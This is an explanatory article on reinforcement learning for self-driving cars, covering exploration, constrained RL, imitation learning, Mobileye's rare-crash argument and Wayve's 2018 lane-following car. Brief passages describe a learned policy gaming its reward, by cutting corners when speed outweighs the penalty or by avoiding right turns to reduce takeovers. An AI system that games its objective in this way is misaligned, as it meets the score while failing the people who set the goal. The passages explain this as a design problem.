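# Reinforcement learning in road trials of self-driving cars, and why industry keeps it mostly in simulation

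## What it means for a car to learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it towards the actions that score well. The method produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess, games in which a loss does no harm and the next game can start at once. A car that learns by trial and error makes errors while it learns, and on a real road those errors can endanger other people. Since 2007 a few research groups and companies have let real cars learn this way, with a person ready to take over. Most of the industry keeps the trial and error inside simulators and puts only the finished program on the road. A small car that has to stay in its lane on a country road can serve as an example to introduce the ideas behind both practices.

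### States, actions and rewards

Ten times a second, the car's computer reads the *state*, which consists of a picture from a forward-facing camera, the current speed and the current steering angle. It then chooses an *action*, which is a new steering angle and a target speed. Each action earns a number called the *reward*, which in this example is the car's forward speed. An *episode* is one attempt at the road. It starts with the car in the middle of the lane and ends when the safety driver takes control because the car is leaving the lane. Speed added up over time gives distance, so the car earns the highest total reward by travelling as far as possible before the driver steps in. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used nearly these definitions for a car that the British company Wayve trained to follow a lane.

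A safety driver is a trained person who watches the system and can override it at any moment, typically by braking, steering or pressing an emergency stop. Each takeover is an *intervention*, and many interventions appear in official reports as *disengagements*.

The *policy* is the rule that turns each state into an action. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers. In the example, the policy takes in the camera picture and steers the car. In other systems, one part detects the lanes and other road users, a *planner* chooses the path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into movements of the wheel and pedals. RL may train only the planner in such a car.

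A Markov decision process consists of these states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It assumes that, given the present state, the next one does not depend on anything earlier, as Haydari and Yilmaz (2020) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. A single photograph is enough to describe the present state on an empty lane, but not in traffic, because it does not show whether the van ahead is braking.

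Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k decisions ahead is worth γᵏ of an immediate one. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9. At ten decisions a second, that gives a reward one second away about 35% of its full weight, and a reward five seconds away about half a percent. This is tolerable for a slow car in a lane and would be a bad choice for a motorway merge. The RL objective is then to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

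J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce.

The *value* of a state is the same sum counted from that state onwards. If the car moves at a steady 3 metres per second and γ is 0.9, the value in the middle of the lane, under a policy that keeps it there, is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30. If the car is heading for the verge and the driver will take over after two more decisions, the value is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. From the middle of the lane, holding straight is therefore worth 30, while jerking the wheel so that the car heads for the verge is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5.7, or about 8.1. The immediate reward is 3 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what follows. Many RL algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

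### Mistakes on purpose

At the start of training the estimates are guesses. The program cannot learn that the verge is worth 5.7 until the car has headed for it, probably several times. It therefore has to try actions that it does not currently rate best, which is called *exploration*. The simplest method in Haydari and Yilmaz's survey is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-rated action otherwise. If that probability is 5%, a car that makes ten decisions a second will issue a random steering command every two seconds on average.

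Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the policy's actions. The noise wanders and then drifts back, and they describe a trade-off in tuning it. Larger noise takes the car through more kinds of situation, while smaller noise that returns quickly to its average is easier for the safety driver to anticipate. An exploring policy makes errors through lack of skill, as a human learner does, but it also makes errors that its designers introduced deliberately.

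Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that research on RL with neural networks generally assumed the program was free to try any behaviour, which may be unacceptable for a machine that works near people. One remedy is to include a penalty in the reward, say minus 50 whenever a wheel crosses the lane marking. But if the car is also rewarded for each metre it travels, a policy can still score higher by cutting a corner when the extra speed earns more than the penalty subtracts.

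A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two accounts apart. Alongside the reward, each step has a cost c, and the expected discounted cost must stay at or below a limit d:

maximise J(π), subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

For the lane-following car, c could be 1 at every step when a wheel is over the lane marking and 0 otherwise. Extra speed cannot make up for breaking the limit. Designers can add further costs, such as for harsh braking or driving close to a cyclist, each with its own limit.

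The protection is weaker than it looks because the limit applies to an average. If nine drives in ten have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0.5. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out a stricter version, in which the expected remaining cost must stay within a threshold after every possible sequence of events. This rules out policies that are safe on average only because they rarely get into situations they handle badly. A single drive can still exceed the threshold, because it applies to the expected cost.

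The definition requires the final policy to meet the cost limit but places no condition on the policies that drive the car during training. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm to address this gap. Each update has to stay close to the previous policy and meet the cost limit as estimated from recent experience. They proved that each new policy nearly satisfies the limit, though the worst-case overshoot grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is a factor of 100 when γ is 0.9. They tested the method on simulated walking robots, so exceeding the limit posed no danger to people.

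### Copying a human driver

*Imitation learning* avoids exploration. In its simplest form, called behaviour cloning, engineers record a person driving, then train the policy to give the same command the person gave in each recorded state. This needs no reward and no deliberate errors, and car companies can collect huge numbers of recordings.

Its weakness shows up when the copy drives. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain very few pictures taken from half a metre too far to the right. When slightly wrong steering takes the car there, the policy has few examples to draw on, so it makes larger errors and the car drifts further. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces knowledge of it back to 1988 and the beginnings of imitation learning.

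*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic estimate of how an imitating policy's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the human visited. Over T consecutive decisions, it may make its first mistake at any point, and every decision after that may be wrong too. With T chances of a first mistake and up to T wrong decisions following each, the total can reach T²ε. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) points out that T reaches 1,200 in one minute of driving at 20 decisions a second. At an error rate of one in 100,000 decisions, multiplying T by ε gives 0.012 mistakes a minute, while the worst-case formula gives up to about 14.

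Ross and colleagues also tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. They succeeded when they let the program steer, had the expert supply the correct command for each situation it got into, and trained it on those examples as well. After 15 rounds of one lap each, it no longer fell off. But the program had to make mistakes to collect the useful examples, and the game put the kart back on the track after each fall.

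Researchers disagree about how fast the errors must compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with a suitable measure of training error and a network able to represent the expert exactly, the shortfall behind a consistent expert grows in proportion to T rather than the square of T. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such proofs require the learner to match the expert more closely than is possible when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. They found problems in which the error of smooth, simple policies grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can policies trained on recordings that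 cover a wide enough range of situations.

The second paper is closer to driving, but it proves only that hard cases exist, and lane-following need not be one of them. Kieto trained a small network on 3.3 hours of recordings and reports that it drove for hours in a simulator without a collision, though there was no other traffic and the lane path came from the simulator's own map.

How accurately a policy predicts human driving in recordings is a poor guide to how well it drives. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three policies for openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The one trained purely on recordings predicted the human's path best but failed to drive in a simulator. The two trained in simulators predicted the path slightly less accurately, but later steered users' cars.

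In *DriveMLP* (2026), Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, working mainly at Mercedes-Benz, trained one version of a planner network by behaviour cloning and another by RL in simulation, with a reward for staying close to the human's recorded path. They scored both out of 100 on nuPlan, a simulated benchmark built from human driving in four cities. The cloned version scored 54 when the surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements and 32 when they reacted to the planner. The RL version scored 90 and 87. Both versions learned from human driving, but only the RL version practised recovering from its own deviations. The gap is so wide partly because plain cloning is a weak baseline, since the best specialised imitation planner in their comparison scored 90 and 83.

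### Three meanings of "RL on the road"

News reports and company announcements use the same phrase for three practices that carry very different risks.

In *on-road learning*, the literal case of trial and error, the policy explores by driving a real vehicle and changes with the experience it gathers. Wayve's 2018 car learned this way. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an unmanned ground vehicle that also did so, learning from the moments when a person took over. Because the policy changes as the car drives, the program running in the afternoon is no longer the one the engineers tested in the morning.

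In the second practice, the policy learns in a simulator, and engineers stop it from changing before they put it in the car. This is called a *frozen policy*, and moving it from simulator to vehicle is called *sim-to-real transfer*. The hundred cars that tried to smooth traffic on Interstate 24 in Tennessee used this approach. A frozen policy can still make mistakes on the road, where things may look or move differently than in the simulation. But it doesn't try out actions there in order to learn, and engineers can test the exact program that will drive the car.

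*Offline RL* learns from a fixed set of logs produced by human drivers or earlier software, without trying out actions of its own. Unlike imitation, it uses a reward attached to each logged decision. If half the drivers in the logs brake late, imitation reproduces the mixture, while offline RL can learn to favour the half that did better. But the logs contain no evidence about actions that nobody took, so the estimated value of such an action can be far too high. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to recorded behaviour. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported no significant use of the approach in real self-driving vehicles.

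The evidence since then is encouraging but modest. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports that offline RL on driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo beat the best imitation policy trained on the same data. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) ran a closer comparison for the truck maker TRATON, using the same network and data for every method. On the main nuPlan test with reacting traffic, imitation scored 82.4, ordinary offline RL 83.4, and their version of offline RL 84.3. These differences are weak evidence, because scores varied by one or two points between checkpoints of the same training run. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to offline RL, since it too learns without driving.

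### Where the car drives

The test site matters as much as the method, because it determines who else is exposed to risk. On a *public road*, anyone may be present, and none of them has agreed to take part in an experiment. The owner of a *private road* can restrict access, but the road may still have ordinary hazards and other traffic. Kendall and colleagues worked on 250 metres of private road and met other drivers often enough that their software had a command for discarding an interrupted episode. A *closed course* is a test track or similar site where the organisers decide which vehicles are present and what they do. Selim and colleagues ran their policy on a full-sized truck on a snow-covered track, where the car that overtook it was part of the test.

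## First experiments and first warnings, 2007 to 2017

During a research stay at Sebastian Thrun's Stanford University laboratory in 2006, the German computer scientist Martin Riedmiller let a real car learn to steer by trial and error. In *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007) reported that the car learned only from its own driving data, without a simulator or a mathematical model of how it moves.

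### Steering along a line

The car had to follow a fixed line around a test course with no obstacles, using GPS to find its position. A set of lecture slides by Riedmiller, *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, lists the six numbers that made up the state: the car's sideways distance from the line, how fast that distance was changing, the speed of the rear wheels, the car's heading error, how well its rate of turn matched the bend, and the steering wheel's current angle. Each action was a change in the steering wheel's angle, so the program learned to steer but not to choose a speed.

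Riedmiller scored the driving with penalties to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. A decision carried no penalty if the car was within 5 centimetres of the line and the program left the steering wheel where it was. Otherwise the penalty was 0.01. The steering condition discouraged constant small corrections. Straying more than half a metre from the line counted as a failure and carried a penalty of 1.

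Four people rode in the car, and a separate fall-back controller was available while the program learned. After less than 20 minutes of driving, the car steered without failures and, in Riedmiller's words, "reasonably" smoothly. According to a student report by Nikolov, *Maschinelles Lernen zur Steuerungsoptimierung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs*, the car drove at up to 9 metres per second (32 km/h), and after 16 minutes of learning it stayed within half a metre of the line for a full lap.

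### Fitting the whole batch

The learning algorithm was Neural Fitted Q Iteration (NFQ), which Riedmiller (2005) introduced. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future penalty for taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. While driving, the program picks the available steering change with the lowest Q.

Earlier programs typically adjusted such a network after every single decision. All of a network's estimates depend on the same adjustable numbers, so a correction made in a left-hand bend can spoil what the network had learned about the straight. Riedmiller thought this was the main reason why these programs often needed tens of thousands of episodes. NFQ keeps all the old experience and trains on it together:

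1. The car drives, and the computer stores each decision as a record of the state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. For every stored record, the computer calculates a target: the cost of that decision plus the lowest Q that the present network gives for any action in s′. If the decision led to a failure, the target is simply 1.
3. The computer trains the network on all the targets at once, until its outputs match them closely.
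4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new network. The car can then drive with the improved policy and add fresh records to the store.

Suppose one decision takes the car to 40 centimetres from the line, and the current network estimates a future cost of 0.15 for the best action from there. If later costs count in full, the target for that decision is 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16. Each repetition carries information about costs back by one more decision, so the program gradually learns to correct its steering well before the half-metre limit.

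NFQ took 197 episodes on average, or just under five minutes of simulated time, to find a successful policy on a simulated test in which a cart must move to the middle of a track while balancing a pole. According to Riedmiller's slides, an earlier method that updated its networks as it went along took more than 100,000 episodes. Needing so few episodes made it practical to learn on a real car.

At ten decisions a second, 20 minutes of driving would produce 12,000 records. This is plenty for learning how six numbers relate to a steering command, because a car going around a course meets similar offsets and bends repeatedly. The records could not teach the car to brake for a pedestrian or give way at a junction, because they contained no such events and none of the six numbers could have represented them.

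The 20 minutes also exclude the engineers' own work. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) recall in *NFQ2.0* that using NFQ on real machines took a lot of tuning and careful design of the states and actions. Policies did not improve steadily from one episode to the next, so people had to pick out the good ones by hand. Riedmiller's authorship makes this qualification of the early results credible. Still, the method also worked outside Stanford, on Nikolov's one-tenth scale model car, which learned to follow a lane in three minutes at walking pace.

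Lange and colleagues regard NFQ as groundwork for later deep RL methods, although Wayve claimed that its 2018 experiment was the first demonstration of deep RL on a real car.

### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

The Stanford car could drift half a metre off the line without hurting anyone, and an unskilled program would do so often enough to learn from it. Crashes in traffic are both dangerous and rare. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this rarity undermines the usual RL objective.

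One attempt to merge into traffic is an episode, and its total reward is R. Without a crash, R ranges from −1 for a failed merge to 1 for a smooth, successful one. A crash has probability p and gives R = −r, where the designers choose the penalty r. Crashes therefore contribute −p × r to the expected reward.

Suppose the probability p of a crash during a merge is one in a million. Someone who merges ten times a day would then crash while merging about once in 270 years. If the designers set the crash penalty r at 1,000, crashes lower the expected reward by only 0.001. A pushy policy that completes one more merge in every thousand gains 0.002, so it scores better than a cautious policy that never crashes. Pushiness can gain at most 2, so p × r has to be about 2 to outweigh any possible gain. The penalty must therefore be on the order of 1/p, here a million or more.

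Such a large penalty makes R extremely erratic. The variance of R is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average square, while the average itself is no further from zero than pr + 1. This gives

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1)²

With r = 1/p, the right-hand side is 1/p − 4. For p = 10⁻⁶, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, although the rewards for crash-free merges differ by at most 2.

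In this example, crashes contribute −1 to the expected reward. If engineers average R over 100,000 merges, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no crash, in which case the average leaves out the risk entirely. A single crash lowers the average by 10, ten times what it should. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of merges, so estimating the expected reward to within about 0.1 takes some 100 million merges. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put their example merge at roughly 250 decisions, or 25 seconds. At 25 seconds each, 100 million merges would take 79 years of continuous driving. The Mobileye researchers wanted p to be nearer to one in a billion, which raises the figure to 79,000 years.

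Ten thousand simulators running at normal speed could cover 79 years of driving in three days. But that would evaluate only one policy, and RL needs a new estimate each time the policy changes. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same simulators would need almost eight years per estimate.

The noise also affects the learning. The Mobileye team used a *policy gradient* method, which makes the actions taken in an episode more or less likely in proportion to that episode's R. They preferred it to methods like NFQ, which assume a Markov decision process, because the behaviour of other drivers may not fit that assumption. Engineers usually reduce the noise in a policy gradient by subtracting from R a baseline, such as the average reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not solve the problem, because the baseline has to come from the same erratic data.

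### Learned goals and fixed safety rules

Their solution was to split the policy into two parts. A learned part sets goals, which they call *Desires*, and a hand-written planner turns those goals into a path that obeys fixed safety rules. The learned part then handles comfort and negotiation with other drivers, where useful feedback is frequent, and no longer has to learn from crashes to avoid them.

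They worked this out for a double merge, in which cars arrive from the left and the right and some on each side need to cross to the other. The learned part chooses a target speed and a position across the road, in half-lane steps. It also labels every nearby vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of. The planner then looks for the path over the next second that best fits these choices. If a van is labelled "give way", for example, a path scores worse if it brings the car to the crossing point less than half a second after the van.

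Under the safety rules, the planner may never choose a path that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The car should therefore follow only paths that pass these checks, even if the learned part chooses its goals badly. The cars on Interstate 24 later had a related safeguard, hand-written code around a learned policy.

The researchers also broke the choice of goals into a series of smaller decisions. The program first decides whether to change lane. If it does, it decides whether to go now, stay in its lane for the moment, or "push" by moving onto the lane marking. It then chooses whether to speed up or slow down, and finally labels the other vehicles. Some of these choices show their effects within two or three seconds, so the program can learn them from episodes of 20 to 30 time steps instead of 250. The shorter episodes reduce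 the variance that comes from long chains of decisions.

Training began with imitation of human drivers and continued with RL in a simulator, where all the exploration took place. Half of the simulated cars learned while the other half kept their policies fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. Mobileye's *Driving Policy* page also describes RL in increasingly complex simulations.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the merge as a demonstration and say that others could not reproduce it because it relied on Mobileye's own software and data. They published videos but no crash rates or comparison with a policy learned as a whole. The case for dividing the policy therefore depends on the mathematics and on how trustworthy the planner is.

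### Whether a program can still learn safety

The calculation is correct for a program that learns about crashes only by having them, at the rate they would naturally occur. Such a program needs 1/p episodes on average to have one crash. But engineers can change both how the program learns about crashes and how often it encounters them.

One option is to penalise events that come before crashes. The Stanford car learned from a half-metre limit without needing to hit anything. In traffic, designers could penalise a gap of less than half a second between two vehicles. If such a gap occurred in one merge in a thousand, the program would receive a thousand penalties for every crash at p = 10⁻⁶. But a policy may learn to avoid the events its designers thought of and still crash in some other way.

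Engineers can also make crashes more common in a simulator. Suppose they choose the starting situations so that one merge in ten ends in a crash, which is 100,000 times too often. They correct for this by dividing the penalty for each simulated crash by 100,000, from −1,000,000 to −10. The variance drops from about a million to about ten, so roughly a thousand merges give an estimate that previously took 100 million. But the engineers have to know the factor of 100,000. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as they do in the simulator, the estimated risk may be wrong by a similar factor, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

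A constrained Markov decision process counts crashes separately from the reward, so designers can limit the crash probability directly and no longer need a penalty of a million. But measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% still takes about 100 million merges. The enormous variance comes from having too few crashes to learn from, which counting them separately does not change.

The argument is a strong case against having a program learn safety from rare crashes on ordinary drives, though it does not prove that a program cannot learn safety. It applies even more to a real car than to a simulator.

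The hand-written planner can also fail, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that its constraints guarantee safety, because it checks each path against where it predicts other vehicles will be. The check leaves out a cyclist whom the sensors miss, and a driver who swerves unexpectedly may leave the car with no safe path. Engineers would need billions of merges to show by driving alone that such failures happen less than once in a billion merges, however the software was made. People can, however, read and analyse fixed rules before the car moves. Mobileye's follow-up, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), covers the minimum safety requirements for a self-driving car and how to verify that it meets them.

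## Wayve's 2018 car that learned to follow a lane

Mobileye's argument was about crashes, which are too rare to learn from. Leaving the lane is a much more common mistake, and a beginner may do it every few metres. In 2018 Wayve, a start-up founded by the Cambridge researchers Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, used this mistake to train a full-sized car, with a safety driver who took over each time. The car steered from a camera image and chose its own speed, whereas the Stanford car of 2007 had followed a GPS line using six measured numbers.

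### The car and the road

The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater that weighs 500 kg and can reach 80 km/h. Kendall and colleagues fitted motors to its steering and brake, took electronic control of the throttle, and mounted one camera at the front of the roof. A single computer in the car handled both driving and learning. The policy issued a steering angle and a target speed ten times a second, and a conventional controller running 100 times a second carried them out.

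An episode on the 250-metre stretch of private road ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h.

The reward was forward speed alone, so after a takeover the program lost only the reward it would have received by driving on. The speed limit worked the same way, because driving faster increased the reward until the car passed 10 km/h, which ended the episode.

The engineers could have rewarded the car for staying near the middle of the lane, but it would then have needed a separate system to find the lane. Kendall and colleagues also thought that such a reward could only be as good as its designers' intuition. Wayve took its learning algorithm from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015). Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues had tested the algorithm on a racing game, among other tasks, and rewarded the game's car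 for its speed along the direction of the track. A game can supply that direction exactly, whereas a real car would have to work it out.

Kendall and colleagues describe the value of a state as the average distance the car travels before a takeover, but this would be exact only without discounting. With their discount factor of 0.9, a car moving steadily at 10 km/h has a discounted distance of 2.8 metres, whether it travels 50 metres or five kilometres before a takeover.

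### An actor and a critic

The Stanford program chose from a list of possible steering changes. Wayve found in a simulator that choosing from a fixed list made the driving jerky, so it let the steering angle and speed vary continuously. But searching infinitely many actions for the best one at every decision would be too slow. Lillicrap and colleagues' algorithm, *deep deterministic policy gradients* (DDPG), avoids the search by training two networks. The *actor* is the policy π. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a) as the Stanford network did, except that it counts rewards instead of penalties and assumes that the actor makes the later choices.

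Training adjusts the critic until its estimates satisfy this equation as closely as possible:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ₊₁ + γ(1 − dₜ) Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Here r is the reward that follows the action, and d is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car is moving at 2.5 metres per second and the critic's estimate is 22 both now and for the next state. If the drive continues, the right-hand side is 2.5 + 0.9 × 22 = 22.3, so the estimate was 0.3 too low. If the driver takes over, the second term disappears, leaving 2.5. The estimate was 19.5 too high, and training lowers it for that steering command in that situation.

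The actor learns from the critic's slope. If w stands for the actor's adjustable numbers, each update changes them in proportion to

average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_w π(s), with a = π(s)

The first factor is how much the critic's estimate would change if the car steered slightly further to one side or drove slightly faster. The second is how much each of the actor's numbers affects that steering or speed. If steering slightly further left would raise the estimate, the update makes the actor steer slightly further left in similar states.

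Since each network learns from the other's output, errors can compound. Lillicrap and colleagues therefore calculated the right-hand side of the critic's equation with slowly changing copies of both networks. At each update, each copy moved a thousandth of the way towards the current version of its network. In many of their simulated tasks, the program learned very poorly without these copies.

### Reusing takeovers and adding noise

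Like the Stanford program, Wayve's program trained on stored records of its decisions. Between episodes, it ran 250 training steps on 64 records each. That makes 16,000 draws from a store of perhaps a thousand records, so it used each one many times.

Wayve's system drew records with larger critic errors more often. This method, *prioritised replay*, comes from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). Wayve made the probability of drawing a record proportional to its error, so the takeover in the example, with an error of 19.5, would come up 65 times as often as the uneventful decision, with an error of 0.3. This matters when a whole episode contains only one takeover, but it also distorts the averages, as if takeovers were more common than they are. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by giving frequently drawn records less weight in each update, though they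 suspect that a small bias does little harm early in training. Kendall and colleagues describe no such correction.

For exploration, the program added noise x to the actor's commands:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

The constant μ is the level to which the noise returns, θ sets how quickly it returns, and σ scales a fresh random number ε. The best settings in Wayve's simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. If μ is 0, each decision keeps 40% of the previous noise and adds a random amount of about 0.4. The noise then has a typical size of 0.44, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Wayve adjusted the noise for the Twizy so that it would behave much like the simulated car.

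The simulator settings also halved the noise only every 250 episodes. If Wayve kept that schedule on the road, the noise shrank by about 3% over 11 episodes. The car would have swerved nearly as much at the end of training as at the start, and any skill would have shown only in test runs, when the noise was off.

### Compressing the picture

The network was small. The actor and the critic shared four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and each then had a single layer of eight units before its output.

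Wayve tried two ways of handling the picture. In the simpler one, the network took in the raw pixels and learned about roads only from rewards and takeovers. In the other, the picture was first compressed by a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. A second term in the training objective keeps the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.

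The autoencoder can learn from every frame because it needs no reward, while a takeover happens only once per episode. Wayve trained the autoencoder during the trial, using five episodes of purely random driving. The actor and critic then took far fewer numbers as input.

In the simulator, compressing the images brought little advantage, and the program reliably learned from raw images within ten episodes. Compression helped a great deal on the real road, which Kendall and colleagues attributed to the greater visual complexity of real scenes. But an autoencoder isn't trained to pick out what matters for driving, so it may use as much of its compressed representation to describe a hedge as the edge of the lane. The team expected that for harder driving, rewards and takeovers would also have to shape what the encoder keeps.

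### Train, test, undo and done

A simulator can return a car to its lane automatically, but on the road a person has to do it, and other things can interrupt an episode. Kendall and colleagues therefore built the training around four commands and let the safety driver choose which came next.

After *train*, the car drove with noise until the driver took over, and the computer then updated the networks. It skipped the update in the first few episodes to gather varied experience. After *test*, the car drove without noise and the networks did not change. *Undo* discarded the previous episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. The team used *done* to end the experiment once the test reward stopped rising.

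The undo command kept the critic from learning from misleading takeovers. If the safety driver braked because another driver wanted to use the road, the record would look exactly like a takeover for bad steering, even if the car had been steering well. Without the command, prioritised replay would sample that record repeatedly.

Each round of updates took about 25 seconds. Moving the car back to the middle of the lane took about ten seconds, and the computer worked on the updates during that time.

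### What the car achieved

Kendall and colleagues compared both versions with a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed and one that acted at random.

| Method | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per intervention in test | Interventions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Driving straight | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
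| RL from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| RL from compressed pictures | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no interventions | 0 |

The comparison with driving straight matters most, because a car could follow a straight enough road without learning anything. Driving straight needed eleven takeovers in 250 metres, so this road was not straight enough for that.

The training distances are very short. At no more than 10 km/h, driving 195.5 metres takes at least 70 seconds, or about 700 decisions. The rest of the 15 minutes went on updates, resets and other steps in the procedure. The distance is also shorter than the road, so in the final test the policy must have driven at least 54 metres that it had never covered in training. At least some of what it had learned about keeping to a lane therefore carried over to the next stretch of the same road.

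With compressed images, the car covered an average of 18 metres per training episode, less than it managed by driving straight. The noise and the poor driving in the first episodes probably explain much of this.

The test figures come from very little driving. For the random and straight policies, the averages in the table exactly equal 250 metres divided by the number of takeovers, so each seems to come from a single trip down the road. The raw-pixel figure does not fit this pattern, since one takeover in 250 metres would give an average of 250. Most likely the car drove 143.2 metres, the driver took over, and the test ended.

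### How much the evidence supports

The table gives each method's best performance, but not the number of attempts or how much their results varied. With DDPG, results can vary enormously. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained it five times to play the racing game from images, the best run scored 1,876 and the average was −402. Some runs learned to complete a circuit, while others learned nothing sensible.

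Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had already warned about this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained another RL algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, which determines things like a network's initial numbers. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed by a statistically significant amount. They called the practice of reporting only the top runs potentially misleading. The problem persisted, and Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) still saw a need for a long guide to running such experiments properly, which they wrote as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*.

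A best run is enough to show that something is possible, and Wayve showed that a real car can learn to follow a lane from camera images within minutes. But a best run is weak evidence that compressed images work better than raw pixels, since one lucky run could account for the gap between 11 and 35 episodes. It also can't support the team's statement that compression made learning more reliable, because it doesn't show how often a method fails.

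The result is narrower still because Wayve trained and tested the car on the same 250 metres of road, and used test runs there to decide when to stop training. The table has no results from a second road, and the task involved no traffic, junctions or pedestrians.

The car learned "from scratch" only in the sense that its networks started with random numbers. Before the road trial, Wayve had built a simulator that randomly generated country roads with varying weather, road surfaces and lane markings. Its engineers used the simulator to choose the learning rate, the number of updates between episodes and the rule for ending an episode. Ending episodes early, before the car had strayed far, produced better policies. The 15 minutes do not include this work, just as Riedmiller's 20 minutes did not include his. The settings carried over to a real car with only the noise adjusted, which is a point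 in the method's favour.

Few researchers have a full-sized car to experiment with, so others could not easily check the result, as Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They built a version of the task around a $250 model car that drives on three miniature tracks. An autoencoder reduced each camera picture to 20 numbers, and a newer actor-critic algorithm learned from the moments when the car left the track. The algorithm learned to drive in less than five minutes of interaction. They also released the path the car took in every training episode. Their work makes it unlikely that Wayve's success was a fluke, though a model car on a track with clear edges is an easier case.

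Harder routes have taken far more training. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on a route with a sharp turn, and it needed about 80,000 steps before it could finish without a takeover.

### Limits that Wayve named

Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that the reward contains no destination, so a car at a junction has no reason to turn one way or the other. Worse, the car may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres. In Britain, where turning right means crossing oncoming traffic, a car that only turns left will have fewer takeovers. They suggested making the reward depend on the route command the car has received.

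Kendall and colleagues also recognised that the learning signal weakens as the car improves. The car that drove straight needed 44 takeovers per kilometre. A much better car might need only one every 100 kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, the driver would then intervene once every two hours, or once in 72,000 of the car's decisions. Prioritised replay can make more use of that one record but can't add new ones. This is a milder form of Mobileye's problem with crashes. Kendall and colleagues expected that a car better than human drivers would need a different reward, designed with careful attention to safety and ethics.

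The policy also had no memory: it saw one picture at a time, although the cause of a takeover may lie many decisions back. The researchers proposed networks that combine pictures over time. They hoped to train the image compressor on ordinary dashcam recordings, since that training needs no rewards. They also suggested building simulators realistic enough that a policy trained there could drive a real car directly.

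### What the public heard

The press made larger claims for the experiment than Wayve's paper did. New Atlas' *AI algorithm teaches a car to drive from scratch in 20 minutes* said the car had learned to follow a lane "more or less indefinitely", but the reported test was 250 metres long. The Next Web's *This startup can teach a car how to drive itself* (2018) called Wayve's vehicles "early-stage level five autonomous", although it added that much work remained. A level five car can drive itself anywhere a person could, with nobody ready to take over, whereas the Twizy needed a safety driver throughout.

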